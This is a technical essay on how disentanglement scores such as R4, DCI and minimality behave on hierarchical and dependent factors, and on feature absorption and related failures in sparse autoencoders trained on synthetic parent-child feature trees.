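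The FactorVAE score is based on which dimension varies least in a batch where one factor is constant. In a batch of moons, the dimensions for shine, angle and jet length are all 0, so they are as constant as the shape dimension and the score can't be used to identify it.

The DCI function in *metrics.py* takes the factors first and the dimensions second, and trains models to predict the dimensions from the factors. Eastwood and Williams defined DCI using models that predict the factors from the dimensions. Unless the experiment passed the arguments in reverse order, its DCI "disentanglement" score was closer to completeness.

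The supervised model tests only for scores that are too low, so a metric that always returned 1 would pass. Ross and Doshi-Velez therefore also checked whether the scores of two imperfect Spaceshapes models reflected what the models' dimensions did.

| Model | R4 | Conditional R4 |
|---|---|---|
| COFHAE, best run | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.47 | 0.69 |

The COFHAE model had moved position down the hierarchy, with a separate pair of dimensions for the x and y of each shape, as in the worked example. Conditional R4 does not penalize this. The score rises from 0.79 to 0.89, which is less than one might expect, because other variables scored lower, with jet length falling from 0.98 to 0.89.

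Images without jets had inflated the score for jet length. Five images in six have no jet, and for those the factor and the dimension are both 0, so any model predicts them correctly. With jet length uniform between 0 and 1, an $R^2$ of 0.89 among ships with jets becomes 0.97 over all images, so the score among ships with jets is fairer.

β-TCVAE had merged up. One of its dimensions followed phase for moons and shine for stars, and jet length to a lesser extent. R4 gave these matches low marks, because the recorded phase is 0 whenever the image is not a moon. Conditional R4 counted them. The ranking of the two models is the same on both scores, but the gap shrinks from 0.32 to 0.20, so more than a third of COFHAE's lead on R4 disappears once the score ignores placement in the tree.

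### Blind spots

R4 has had little outside scrutiny. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested many scores on representations they constructed by hand and found that each of the common ones fails in some ordinary setting. They did not test R4, and their analysis leaves out discrete factors. R4's weak points therefore have to be inferred from its formula and from failures found in similar scores.

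R4's most obvious limitation is that it does not penalise surplus dimensions. It uses only the best match for each factor, so a representation with one dimension for x scores 1, and so does one with ten identical copies of that dimension or one that adds a thousand dimensions of noise. Those thousand useless dimensions would be a serious defect for a person trying to interpret the representation. DCI completeness is designed to penalise the ten copies.

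Information about a factor can also leak into other dimensions without changing the score. Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, consider a factor that one dimension encodes correctly but that two others also encode jointly, through the exclusive-or of their values. Neither of the two carries any information about the factor alone. The leak would not change R4, even if each of them did carry such information. They propose neuron knockout, which removes the matched dimension, trains a network to predict the factor from the rest, and measures how far accuracy drops. If accuracy hardly drops, the other dimensions also encode the factor.

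Mahon and colleagues also object to scores that match one dimension to several factors. In their example, one dimension agrees with colour 75% of the time and with shape 75% of the time, while the other is noise. R4 gives both factors 0.75 from the same dimension. If the noisy dimension then learns shape with 70% accuracy, the representation has clearly improved, but Mahon and colleagues calculate that MIG, DCI and SAP all fall. R4 stays at 0.75 because the first dimension is still the best match for both factors.

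They propose requiring a different dimension for each factor. That rule would break conditional R4, which exists partly to let one dimension encode phase for moons and shine for stars. A compromise would require different dimensions only for factors that can be active in the same image.

R4 can also be too harsh when a factor naturally needs more than one dimension, as the teapot's rotation did. If a network stores a full rotation as a sine and a cosine, the sine alone leaves two possible angles, so the $R^2$ for predicting the angle from it is 0.75, and the R4 score is 0.87. Joshi and colleagues found the same weakness in MCC, a score that pairs each factor with one dimension by correlation. When they spread each factor over more and more dimensions, MCC fell from about 0.85 to about 0.65, while DCI disentanglement stayed near 1.

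R4 does not score chance agreement as 0 for discrete variables. Suppose a representation has a discrete dimension with three equally likely values that have nothing to do with the image. Always guessing "not a ship" for the jet label is right for two thirds of the images, and always guessing the same value of the dimension is right for a third, so R4 gives the jet label $\sqrt{2/9}$, or 0.47. Conditional R4, which is computed only on ships, gives 0.41. Reporting the score of a random representation next to the real one, as Joshi and colleagues recommend, would expose the problem. Mahon and colleagues' own accuracy score rescales the result so that chance agreement counts as 0.

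Another weakness of the conditional score is that it takes the learned tree as given. A network could add a needless choice at the root between left and right, with a separate x for each half of the picture. Each x would match perfectly on its own side, so the weighted sum would be 1. H-error would count the extra nodes, so conditional R4 is reliable only when read alongside H-error.

Because of the same leniency, conditional R4 doesn't show whether position is shared across shapes. It is 1 whether a representation has one x for all images or a separate copy for each of the three shapes. Plain R4 differs between the two, but it also changes with the filler value and rewards matching zeros, so the difference between the scores doesn't cleanly measure sharing. Conditional R4 already provides a better measure, because for each factor it finds the set of dimensions that together cover the examples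 where the factor is active. That set has one dimension when position is shared and three when every shape has its own copy, so reporting its size next to the score would show whether position is shared.

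## Boxhead, and scores for variables that depend on each other

All of Boxhead's factors are active in every image, so conditional R4 has no advantage over plain R4, and MIMOSA would have no branches to find. Boxhead is difficult because some of its factors largely determine others.

Chen, Dittadi and colleagues rendered a cube in a 3D scene from ten discrete factors. Five of these are hues for a square on the cube. The program samples a coarse hue first, then samples four fine hues close to it. A viewer sees only four patches in the fine hues, perhaps all roughly green, and has to infer the coarse hue from them.

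The data set has three variants, which differ in how closely the small hues follow the large one. The dependence is strongest in Boxhead 1. A simplified model makes the effect on a score easier to see. In this model, hues are numbers on a line, the large hue has a variance of 1, and each small hue is the large hue plus its own random deviation with standard deviation $s$. The values of $s$ below are illustrative and are not Boxhead's settings.

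| | $s=0.1$ | $s=0.5$ | $s=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a small hue's variance that the large hue explains, $1/(1+s^2)$ | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Share of the large hue's variance that the four small hues explain, $1/(1+s^2/4)$ | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.80 |

When the dependence is strong, a network that stores a single number for the whole square encodes each small hue almost exactly. R4 would barely drop, because it would match all four small hues to that one dimension and give each of them 0.99. When the dependence is weak, the small hues matter more, but no network can recover the large hue exactly because the image doesn't determine it.

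### The experiment

Chen, Dittadi and colleagues trained 480 models, one for each combination of four autoencoder types, two sizes, four settings of β, five random seeds and the three variants. Some were ordinary VAEs with a single layer of dimensions, and others were ladder-type models, which attach groups of dimensions to different depths of the network. The ladder-type models are meant to encode abstract variables in the deepest group, which goes through the most processing, and details in the shallowest.

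The Boxhead paper reports DCI separately for the coarse and fine factors. Ladder-type models generally disentangled the hierarchical factors better than single-layer models. The variant with the strongest dependence had the best likelihood but the worst disentanglement of the fine factors.

The likelihood result is weak evidence of the models' quality, because data with strong dependence contain less information, and a model can reach a better likelihood on them without having learned anything better. Suppose each hue could take 16 values. Four independent small hues would need 4 × 4 = 16 bits per image. If each small hue had to lie within one step of the large hue, the image would need only 4 bits for the large hue and $\log_2 3$ bits for each small one, or about 10.3 bits in total.

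The fall in the fine-factor score needs a different explanation.

### Why dependence rewards mixing

*On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) uses foot length and body height as an example. The two are strongly correlated, yet most people would want a representation to keep them separate. Suppose a VAE whose reference distribution has independent dimensions learns one dimension for each. It draws the two independently when generating people, so it will produce some tall people with tiny feet. The probability it gives to these unrealistic combinations is taken from realistic ones, so its likelihood is lower than the best possible.

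Träuble and colleagues proved this. If the true factors are dependent, the reference distribution has independent dimensions, and a smooth invertible map connects the two, then a model reaches the optimal likelihood only if its representation is entangled. This result is worse for disentanglement than the theorem of Locatello and colleagues, which covers independent factors. There, a disentangled model has the same likelihood as versions that re-mix its dimensions, so a method could still find the disentangled one by chance.

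They then trained 4,260 models on standard image sets altered so that pairs of factors were correlated. In one version, object size rose with the viewing angle, with a spread of 0.2 of the range. Of the 180 models trained on it, the one with the best DCI score still mixed the two factors. One of its dimensions followed the line along which size and angle rise together, and another followed the direction across that line. Using a few labels after training could remove the mixing, as could training on pairs of images that differ in only some factors.

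The same pressure should act on Boxhead's small hues, although the proof covers smooth maps between continuous variables and Boxhead's factors are discrete. This pressure may also help explain why ladder-type models did better. In some ladder designs, the deeper dimensions set the reference distribution for the shallower ones. Such a model can represent "four greens close to this green" directly, and it doesn't meet the proof's assumption that dimensions are independent. Other ladder designs keep the dimensions independent, so the explanation for those would have to be the depth of each group of dimensions.

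### A representation that is right by construction

All of this assumes that DCI measures disentanglement accurately, but a low score for dependent factors could also come from a flaw in the metric. Testing this requires a representation whose quality is known beforehand, like the supervised network that Ross and Doshi-Velez used, or better still one that involves no training.

*Defining and Measuring Disentanglement for non-Independent Factors of Variation* (Almudévar, Ortega and colleagues, 2024) uses fruit as an example. Strawberries are usually red and bananas yellow, so a dimension that encodes only shape still carries information about colour. Suppose half the fruit are strawberries, and 90% of strawberries are red and 90% of bananas yellow. A perfect representation has one dimension for shape and one for colour. As with shape and the jet label in Spaceshapes, the colour dimension also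 carries information about shape, 0.53 of its 1 bit. The perfect representation therefore gets a MIG of 0.47 and a SAP of 0.1.

Their main experiment, in the revised version published as *Rethinking Disentanglement Under Dependent Factors of Variation* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026), has two dials. The first sets the dependence among four factors. Each factor is a weighted sum of four independent random numbers, sorted into five classes:

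$$y_i = \mathrm{bin}\Big(\delta\,\epsilon_i + \tfrac{1-\delta}{3}\sum_{l\neq i}\epsilon_l\Big).$$

At $\delta = 1$, each factor has its own random number, so the factors are independent. At $\delta = 1/4$, all four weights are equal, so the four factors are identical. The second parameter, $\alpha$, mixes the factors into four dimensions in the same way. At $\alpha = 1$, each dimension holds one factor, passed through a cosine that loses no information. At $\alpha = 1/4$, each dimension holds an equal blend of all four.

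A good score should therefore be 1 whenever α is 1, whatever the dependence. Almudévar and colleagues found that none of the established scores they tried managed this:

- MIG, SAP and both DCI scores, disentanglement and completeness, fell short of 1 even with independent factors.
- MIG, SAP, the FactorVAE score and a score called modularity never reached their maximum when the dependence was greatest.
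- DCI disentanglement and completeness hardly changed with the dependence.

For SAP, the first failure follows from the definition. With five equally likely classes, a classifier using an uninformative dimension is still right a fifth of the time, so the gap between the best and second-best accuracy cannot exceed 0.8. The second failure is less serious than it sounds, because at $\delta = 1/4$ the four factors are always equal and there is no separate dimension for factor 3 to identify. The intermediate settings are more informative.

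Their replacement is a pair of scores. Minimality asks how much of what a dimension holds is about a single factor, and sufficiency asks how much of a factor a single dimension holds:

$$m_{ij} = \frac{I(Z_j;Y_i)}{H(Z_j)}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{I(Y_i;Z_j)}{H(Y_i)}.$$

Here $H(Z_j)$ is the entropy of dimension $j$ after binning. The overall minimality score averages each dimension's highest minimality, and the overall sufficiency score averages each factor's highest sufficiency. Neither score subtracts the second-highest value, so they don't penalize a second dimension that is also informative. The perfect fruit representation scores 1 on both. In the experiment, these were the only two scores that behaved as Almudévar and colleagues wanted at every setting.

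Minimality also detects irrelevant content. Adding random noise to otherwise perfect dimensions lowered minimality and left every other score unchanged. The drop is expected, since the noise raises a dimension's entropy without adding information about the factor.

They then turned to trained networks, 36 for each of three image sets, and tested which scores predicted usefulness as they varied the dependence in the test data. Sufficiency tracked how accurately a classifier given 1,000 examples could predict a factor from one dimension, even when the other scores' correlations with accuracy dropped sharply. I would not give this result much weight, because the share of a factor that one dimension holds is nearly the same quantity as the accuracy of predicting the factor from that dimension. A more interesting result is that minimality had a consistently strong correlation with a measure of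 whether a dimension stays the same when the experimenter changes any factor other than its own.

### Predictable factors and surplus dimensions

Joshi and colleagues ran a broader audit on the same principle. They drew factors from a chosen distribution, usually with five factors and 1,000 examples, and computed the representation from them with a fixed formula, so any strange result comes from the metric itself.

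They distinguish factors that are merely correlated from factors that others determine completely. Their example is a circuit with a resistor, where temperature determines resistance, and resistance and current together determine voltage. All four quantities are measurable, but only two can vary freely. A representation with only temperature and current loses no information, and one with all four is equally valid at a different level of description. The representation itself doesn't determine which level is right. Boxhead's hues have much the same structure. If the large hue were exactly the average of the small ones, the five hues would have four degrees of freedom.

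Correlation between the factors was enough on its own to distort two of the scores, in opposite directions. MIG for a perfect representation fell from about 0.8 with independent factors to about 0.2 at a correlation of 0.99. MCC, which pairs factors with dimensions by correlation, was too high for a mixed representation. For example, if each of two dimensions holds its own factor plus half of the other, each dimension correlates at 0.89 with its factor when the factors are independent. When the factors correlate at 0.9, this rises to 0.99, although the formula for the representation hasn't changed. In both cases the score partly measures how well one factor predicts another.

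DCI disentanglement has a version of the same problem when one factor is a function of another, such as its cube. A flexible predictor can then predict the second factor from either dimension, so it splits importance between them and a perfect representation scores below 1. This dip shrank as the number of factors rose from 5 to 20 but did not disappear. There is no dip with a linear predictor, because the dimension that copies the factor exactly already gives a perfect linear fit and the other dimension adds nothing. Joshi and colleagues instead attribute this to a Gaussian variable being uncorrelated with its cube, which is wrong, since the correlation is about 0.77.

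They also report that DCI disentanglement falls to nearly zero under even moderate mixing, and count this as a false negative. But a score near zero seems fair for the representations they test. They multiply the factors by a random rotation, a scaling and another random rotation, and treat the unevenness of the scaling as the degree of mixing. The two random rotations mix every factor into every dimension even when the scaling is uniform.

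A representation can leave out a factor without losing information if other factors determine its value. DCI correctly treated the omission as harmless when the missing factor was a function of one other factor, but no score did so when it depended jointly on two others. Scores can also fail to penalise the omission of factors that do matter. Joshi and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, DCI disentanglement and completeness stay at 1 however many independent factors are missing, because a factor that no dimension predicts gets no weight in the average. With 1,000 examples the disentanglement score did decline, probably because a predictor still assigns small random importances when no dimension is predictive. Only informativeness reliably shows that factors are missing.

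Surplus dimensions that were rescaled copies of others left all the main scores unchanged, but surplus mixtures did not. For a representation that was mixed throughout, DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 dimensions per factor to about 0.80 with 10 per factor. With enough mixtures to choose from, a predictor can probably find one for each factor that depends more on that factor than on the others. Pure noise got an MCC of 0.83 when there were half as many dimensions as examples.

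Based on these results, Joshi and colleagues advise researchers to establish whether the factors are independent before choosing a score, and to have at least ten times as many examples as dimensions if they use MCC. When the representation has surplus dimensions, they recommend reporting several scores and comparing against a representation without the surplus. For correlated factors, they prefer the $R^2$ of predicting the factors from the whole representation. Correlation doesn't disturb this $R^2$ because it is equally high for a separated representation and a linearly mixed one, but for the same reason it can't show whether the representation separates the factors.

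### What a mixed representation deserves

Under both audits, a perfect representation should score 1 regardless of how the factors depend on each other, but the audits differ on imperfect representations. Joshi and colleagues require the score to depend only on the encoder, so that correlating the factors leaves it unchanged. Almudévar and colleagues require the score of a mixed representation to rise as the factors become more dependent.

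In the fruit example, a single dimension could have four values, one for each combination of shape and colour. If shape and colour are independent, its entropy is 2 bits, of which 1 is about shape, so its minimality is 0.5. If they match 90% of the time, its entropy falls to 1.47 bits and its minimality rises to 0.68. Almudévar and colleagues regard the rise as correct, since most of the dimension's information is about shape in this data set. By the other standard, the rise is the same fault that discredits MCC.

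Both standards are defensible. Someone who wants to describe the data at hand can reasonably say that a dimension mixing two nearly identical factors does little harm. Someone who wants the representation to work on new data, where yellow strawberries turn up, cares about the formula. But the second standard has a limit. When the factors are identical, a perfect encoder and one that mixes them produce the same numbers, so any score calculated from those numbers must be the same for both. When the factors are not quite identical, only the examples in which they differ can distinguish the two encoders, and the stronger the dependence, the fewer of those examples there are.

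Almudévar and colleagues list as a defect that DCI hardly responds to dependence, but by the standard of Joshi and colleagues this is a merit.

### Reading Boxhead's scores

DCI's insensitivity to dependence between factors is mildly reassuring for Boxhead. If dependence alone barely changes the score, the poor fine-factor results on Boxhead 1 probably reflect a difference in what the networks learned. The theory of Träuble and colleagues predicts a difference in that direction. The evidence for the insensitivity comes from constructed factors with five discrete classes, a setup close to Boxhead's.

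But the networks may have learned something reasonable. A network could store the average of the four small hues in one dimension and each small hue's deviation from that average in four more. This is a sensible way to encode a hierarchy, because the average estimates the coarse variable and the deviations capture the details. The best model of Träuble and colleagues encoded size and angle in a similar way.

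DCI would score it badly on the fine factors. Predicting any small hue requires the average, so the dimension for the average matters equally for all four and gets a disentanglement of 0. Each deviation matters for one small hue and gets 1. If the importances are shares of explained variance, which is roughly how a predictor built from decision trees assigns them, the weighted score comes to

$$D_{\text{fine}} = \frac{\tfrac34 s^2}{1+s^2},$$

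which is 0.38 for $s=1$, 0.15 for $s=0.5$ and 0.01 for $s=0.1$. The representation is equally good in all three cases, and the score is worst where the dependence is strongest, which is the pattern in the experiment. A network that ignored the small differences and stored only the average would score about as badly on Boxhead 1. Informativeness would hardly separate the two, since the average alone already explains about 99% of each small hue at $s = 0.1$. Using the deviations as the fine factors would separate them at once.

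The coarse score has the opposite weakness. Suppose a network stores the four small hues cleanly and has no dimension for the large one. A predictor of the large hue would average the four dimensions, and none of them would matter for any other coarse factor, so the disentanglement part of DCI would still be 1. Completeness for the large hue would be lower because the importance is spread over four dimensions. If the network had ten dimensions in all, it would be $1-\log_{10}4$, or about 0.40.

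The comparison between types of model is therefore more reliable than the comparison between variants, because the DCI score for the same way of coding colour depends on the variant. Within a variant, the images and factors are the same for every model, so any bias due to the dependence is at least shared. Even there, a single-layer network that codes deviations could score lower than a ladder-type one that codes hues directly, without being worse in any way a user would notice.

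Two checks would take very little work. The first is to score the recorded factors in each variant as if they were a representation, which gives the highest score a perfect network could get. The second is to render new images with independent small hues and score the trained networks on them. Träuble and colleagues saw signs that networks trained on correlated factors can handle unseen combinations, so this test is feasible. It would work only for the fine factors, however, because four unrelated colours have no large hue in Boxhead's sense.

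### One level at a time

Calculating DCI separately for coarse and fine factors divides the factors by level but not the dimensions. Dang-Nhu's *Evaluating Disentanglement of Structured Representations* divides both. It concerns networks that describe a scene as a set of slots, each a small group of dimensions meant to represent one object. The levels are objects and their properties, such as colour or size.

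Dang-Nhu starts from DCI's table of importances, scaled so that the entries sum to 1, and examines one level by summing the entries that differ only at the other level. With two objects, two properties and two slots of two dimensions, the full table is 4 by 4. Summing within slots and objects leaves a 2-by-2 table that shows whether each slot holds one object. Summing across slots and objects leaves another 2-by-2 table, which shows whether the first dimension of every slot holds, say, colour. DCI's entropy calculations then apply to each small table as they do to the full one.

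The gain is clearest for two networks with opposite faults. The first gives each object its own slot but mixes colour and size within that slot. The second mixes both objects' colours in one dimension and their sizes in another.

| | Object level | Property level | Ordinary DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects separate, properties mixed | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Objects mixed, properties separate | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

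Ordinary DCI cannot tell them apart. Dang-Nhu also proves that reporting a score for each level instead of a single figure loses little. If each of $k$ levels scores at least $1-\varepsilon$, ordinary DCI is at least $1-k\varepsilon$, so two levels at 0.9 guarantee an ordinary DCI of at least 0.8.

A network may put the same object in slot 1 for one image and slot 3 for the next. To handle this, Dang-Nhu's procedure alternates between fitting the predictor and reordering each image's slots to suit it, until neither changes.

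The scores conflicted with the usual measure for such networks, which is how well they group an image's pixels by object. On scenes made of several dSprites shapes, the network GENESIS scored 90% at the object level and 72% at the property level. Without the part of its training objective that regularises the representation, its object-level score fell to 64%, while its pixel grouping improved from 85% to 96%. A network can therefore group pixels accurately and still spread the information about each object across slots.

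Applied to Boxhead, the method could treat the layers of a ladder-type model as groups of dimensions and test whether the deepest layer holds the large hue and the shallowest holds the small ones. Dependence between the hues would distort this test too. A ladder with the average in its deepest layer and the deviations in its shallowest has separated the levels as its designers hoped. But at $s=0.1$, about 99% of the importance for predicting the small hues would fall on the deepest layer, so Dang-Nhu's table would place the fine factors at the coarse level.

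## Small trees of parent and child features for testing sparse autoencoders

With Boxhead, a poor score could always mean that the network had stored the hues in some reasonable but unexpected way. Training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on synthetic activations avoids this problem, because the activations are sums of chosen feature directions and the SAE is scored only on whether its latents match them. Several of these tests use no more than a few dozen features, so it is possible to work out by hand what an SAE will do. The calculation shows that when the features form a hierarchy, the training objective favors latents that don't match the chosen directions.

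### Why a parent's latent goes silent

Let $p$ be the direction of a parent feature and $c$ the direction of its child. Both have length 1 and they are at right angles. When the parent fires alone, the activation vector is $p$. When the child fires too, it is $p+c$. The child never fires alone. Two different pairs of latents reconstruct all of these vectors perfectly:

| Example | Faithful latents, $p$ and $c$ | Absorbing latents, $p$ and $(p+c)/\sqrt2$ |
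|---|---|---|
| Parent alone | 1 active | 1 active |
| Parent with child | 2 active | 1 active, at strength $\sqrt2$ |

Training rewards an SAE for using few latents, so it favours the absorbing pair. Many SAEs use an L1 penalty, which depends on the sum of the latents' strengths instead of their number. This also favours absorption, because when both features are present the sum is $\sqrt2$ for the absorbing pair and 2 for the faithful pair. If the parent fires in 25% of examples and the child in 5%, the faithful pair has an L0 of 0.30 and the absorbing pair 0.25. Explained variance is 1 for both. The absorbing pair therefore looks better when judged by L0 and explained variance together, the two numbers that researchers can calculate without ground truth.

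The absorbing pair works because an SAE's encoder and decoder can use different directions for the same latent. The parent's latent can have encoder direction $p-c$, which gives 1 for $p$ and $1-1=0$ for $p+c$, and decoder direction $p$. Comparing decoder directions would show a perfect match for the parent, and only checking when its latent fires would show that it is silent whenever the child is present.

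Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named the failure and tested its cause. They placed four features at right angles in 50 dimensions and trained an SAE with four latents. One feature fired in 25% of examples and the others in 5% each. When the features fired independently, the SAE found all four. The researchers then made one of the rarer features (the child) fire only when the common one (the parent) did, while keeping the child's rate at 5%. The SAE now learned the absorbing pair of latents, and the parent's latent missed a fifth of the parent's firings. It still learned the two independent features correctly. Since the directions and firing rates were the same in both runs, the dependence must have caused the absorption.

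The same pattern appeared in SAEs trained on Google's language model Gemma 2. One latent seemed to detect words that start with S, but it did not fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead, and its direction included some of the "starts with S" direction. When the researchers removed that part, switching off the "short" latent no longer had a significant effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.

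Absorption resembles what Ross and Doshi-Velez call pushing a variable down the tree, because one latent now signals the parent when the child is absent and another signals it when the child is present. They designed their conditional R4 score not to penalize this. It is a more serious problem for SAEs, because people want to use a single latent as a detector. For example, a latent for deceptive text would be a poor detector if it did not activate on one kind of deception.

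The clean result depends on every feature having a fixed strength. According to *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, varying strengths lead to partial absorption, in which the parent's latent sometimes fires weakly and sometimes not at all. For example, if the parent has strength 1.3 and the child 1, the joint latent supplies 1 of each, and the parent's latent supplies the remaining 0.3. If the parent instead has strength 0.8, the parent's latent would have to supply −0.2. Latents cannot be negative, so it stays at zero and the reconstruction is slightly wrong.

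### The Matryoshka tree

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) extends the test from one parent-child pair to a tree. Each feature has its own direction in 20 dimensions and is either on or off. The root is always on and does not count as a feature. Working down from the root, the program switches on each feature with a probability assigned to its branch, but only if its parent is on. For example, if a feature just below the root has a probability of 0.2 and its child has one of 0.25, the child is on in 5% of examples. The activation vector is the sum of the directions of all features that are on. On average, 1.23 features are on at a time.

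The researchers trained a plain SAE and a Matryoshka SAE on these vectors, each with 20 latents to match the number of features. They then plotted the cosine similarity between every latent's decoder direction and every true direction as a grid. For a perfect SAE, the grid would have ones along the diagonal and, if the true directions are at right angles, zeros elsewhere. An absorbing latent would have a similarity of 0.71 to both the parent and the child. They also plotted which latents fired on a batch of examples next to the features that were active.

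The plain SAE's grid showed heavy mixing between parents and children, and its parent latents stopped firing when a child fired. The Matryoshka SAE's grid was nearly diagonal, with small off-diagonal values, and its parent latents kept firing.

The Matryoshka SAE differs in its training loss. Its latents have a fixed order, and it has to reconstruct the input several times, each time using only the first $m$ latents. In the toy experiment the loss is

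$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\Big(\big\|x-\hat x_m\big\|^2+\lambda\,S_m\Big),\qquad \hat x_m=b+\sum_{i\le m} f_i d_i,$$

where $f_i$ is the strength of latent $i$, $d_i$ is its direction, $b$ is a constant offset, and $S_m$ is a sparsity penalty on the first $m$ latents. The set $\mathcal{M}$ contains ten lengths for each batch of examples. The program draws them at random, mostly short ones, but always includes the full length.

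To see why this discourages absorption, take an SAE with two latents, the parent's first. Let the penalty be $\lambda$ for each active latent, and consider an example in which the child is present:

| Latents available | Faithful | Absorbing |
|---|---|---|
| First only | $1+\lambda$ | $2$ |
| Both | $2\lambda$ | $\lambda$ |
| Sum | $1+3\lambda$ | $2+\lambda$ |

With only the first latent available, the faithful SAE reconstructs $p$ but not $c$, for a squared error of 1. The absorbing SAE's parent latent is inactive, so it reconstructs neither direction, for an error of 2. The faithful SAE has the lower total whenever $\lambda$ is below 1/2. A plain SAE's loss is only the middle row, which is always lower for the absorbing SAE.

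### Where the nested loss falls short

The argument assumes that the parent's latent comes first. The earlier post *matryoshka sparse autoencoders* tested the idea on a similar tree in 30 dimensions, and a commenter pointed out that a strong child could come first instead. Leaving out a parent that fires in 30% of examples at strength 2 adds $0.3\times2^2=1.2$ to the average squared error, while leaving out a child that fires in 15% at strength 10 adds 15. The SAE would probably learn the child first and could then absorb the parent into it. In the post's tree, every feature had a strength close to 1, and the Matryoshka SAE matched the ground truth on most runs. Another problem the post raises is that a random cut-off rarely falls between two adjacent latents, so the loss seldom trains one without the other.

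The nested loss also creates an error of its own. When the first latent has to reconstruct the input alone, the direction with the smallest squared error is tilted from $p$ towards $c$, because it then captures a little of the child as well. The tilt is about 13 degrees if the child accompanies a fifth of the parent's firings. This mixing is known as feature hedging. According to *Feature Hedging* (2025), Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging, and reweighting the terms of the loss can improve the balance but does not remove either problem. Hedging may account for the small leftovers in the Matryoshka grid. It may also explain why parent latents fire somewhat more strongly when a child is present, which the post leaves open.

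The toy result carried over to a language model on one measure. Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with an average of 40 active latents and measured absorption with the first-letter task. The absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for the comparable plain SAE. The Matryoshka SAE explained slightly less variance, 70% against 72%. Some loss is expected, because an SAE that doesn't absorb needs two latents where an absorbing one needs one. Comparing designs at equal L0 therefore puts the one that handles the hierarchy correctly at a disadvantage.

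### When a family collapses into one direction

So far, only one child has been active at a time. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, studied what happens when several children of the same parent fire together. In their generator, the parent is not a separate feature that can fire alone. It is a direction $v$ that all its children share. Child $i$ has the direction $u_i=v+\alpha r_i$, where $r_i$ is at right angles to $v$ and to the other children's own directions, and $\alpha$ sets how much the children differ from one another. If $k$ children are active, the activation vector is

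$$x = kv+\alpha\sum_{i\in S} r_i,$$

where $S$ is the set of active children.

Suppose that an SAE pays the squared reconstruction error plus $\lambda$ for every active latent. It could have one latent per child. It then reconstructs the vector exactly with $k$ active latents, at a cost of $\lambda k$. Or it could have a single latent for $v$ and fire it at strength $k$. This costs $\lambda$ for the latent, but it misses the $k$ pieces $\alpha r_i$. They are at right angles to each other and each has a squared length of $\alpha^2$, so the error is $\alpha^2k$. The shared direction is cheaper when

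$$\lambda+\alpha^2k<\lambda k,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \lambda>\frac{\alpha^2k}{k-1}.$$

With $\alpha^2=0.25$, the boundary is 0.5 for two active children and 0.375 for three, and it approaches 0.25 as the number of active children grows. A heavier sparsity penalty, more active children and more similar children all favour the shared direction. With a single active child, giving that child its own latent always has a lower loss.

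Zhang and colleagues call this collapse "absorption", but it is nearly the reverse of what Chanin and colleagues described. In Chanin's case, the child's latent survives and the parent's latent has holes, meaning inputs where it should fire but doesn't. In HiPACE, the parent's direction survives and the children's latents disappear. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the difference and say that their boundary does not predict the holes. The two failures can even move in opposite directions. The Matryoshka loss reduces the holes, but HiPACE predicts that it lowers the boundary for losing child-specific detail to $\alpha^2$, provided that the first latent aligns with $v$.

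The generators also define the correct child direction differently. In HiPACE, the correct latent for a child points along $v+\alpha r_i$, which includes the parent. In the Matryoshka tree, a latent that points along $p+c$ is the error the benchmark was built to expose. The same learned direction could therefore be scored as correct on one benchmark and as an error on the other. As with position in dSprites, the score depends on which description the benchmark uses, though here there is less reason to call either description the natural one.

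The boundary is exact for the two strategies it compares, but an SAE can use others. With two active children and $\alpha^2=0.25$, it could fire the latent of just one child at 1.8 times its normal strength, which leaves an error of 0.45, compared with 0.5 for the shared direction. With two active children, a dictionary of children used this way is never worse than the shared direction, whatever the value of $\alpha$. Zhang and colleagues consider dictionaries that mix the parent with some of the children's own directions, but not this case.

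Zhang and colleagues' synthetic test covered 30 combinations of family size and $\alpha^2$, with 20,000 examples each, and the predicted boundary was always within 15% of the observed one. However, the test calculated the loss of the same two strategies for each example and recorded where the strategy with the lower loss changed, so it mainly confirms that one typical value of $k$ can stand in for the whole distribution. Training real SAEs is a harder test. They did this for 16 combinations, and in 12 of them the switch came within one step of the predicted sparsity setting. The other four all had families of 16 children, and there the SAEs kept a parent latent alongside latents for the children's own directions.

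For SAEs trained on a language model, the evidence is mixed. Zhang and colleagues preregistered a prediction for word families such as fruits. The theory required a strongly negative correlation, but the result was +0.41, which they traced to an effect of family size on their measure. They then developed a different measure on one set of families and froze it before testing it on new ones, where the correlations were −0.61 and −0.91 at two layers of the model. The second result is a fair test of the new measure, but that measure uses family size in place of the number of active children, which can't be observed in a language model.

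### When an SAE recovers almost nothing

These calculations assume that an SAE ends up near the lowest-loss solution. For one parent and one child, *MAIS*, a research agenda by Lionel Levine, proves that the best possible dictionary is the absorbing pair. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) ran an experiment proposed in the agenda to find out when SAEs with many features recover the true directions and when they merge them.

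The generator has 256 features with random directions in 64 dimensions, so the directions overlap. It groups the features into 128 pairs and makes a chosen fraction of the pairs parent and child. An ordinary feature fires in 1 of 32 examples, at a strength between 1 and 2. A child fires in 1 of 1,024 examples, and only when its parent does. Plascencia varied the fraction of nested pairs, the sparsity penalty and the number of latents, and trained 20 SAEs from different starting points for each setting. An SAE counted as recovering the dictionary if every feature had its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95.

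None of the 200 SAEs in the main experiment recovered the features, and none had a latent that met the definition of a merged pair. The reconstructions were nearly perfect. But at the typical setting, the best-matching latent for the median feature had a similarity of only about 0.5 to 0.7, and the share of latents that were active was 10 to 28 times what it should have been. Plascencia calls this the diffuse phase. Doubling the length of training at the best setting changed almost nothing. A further 3,300 SAEs, which covered every setting with a faster training method, also produced no recoveries or merges, though a third of them had only 128 latents, too few to recover 256 features.

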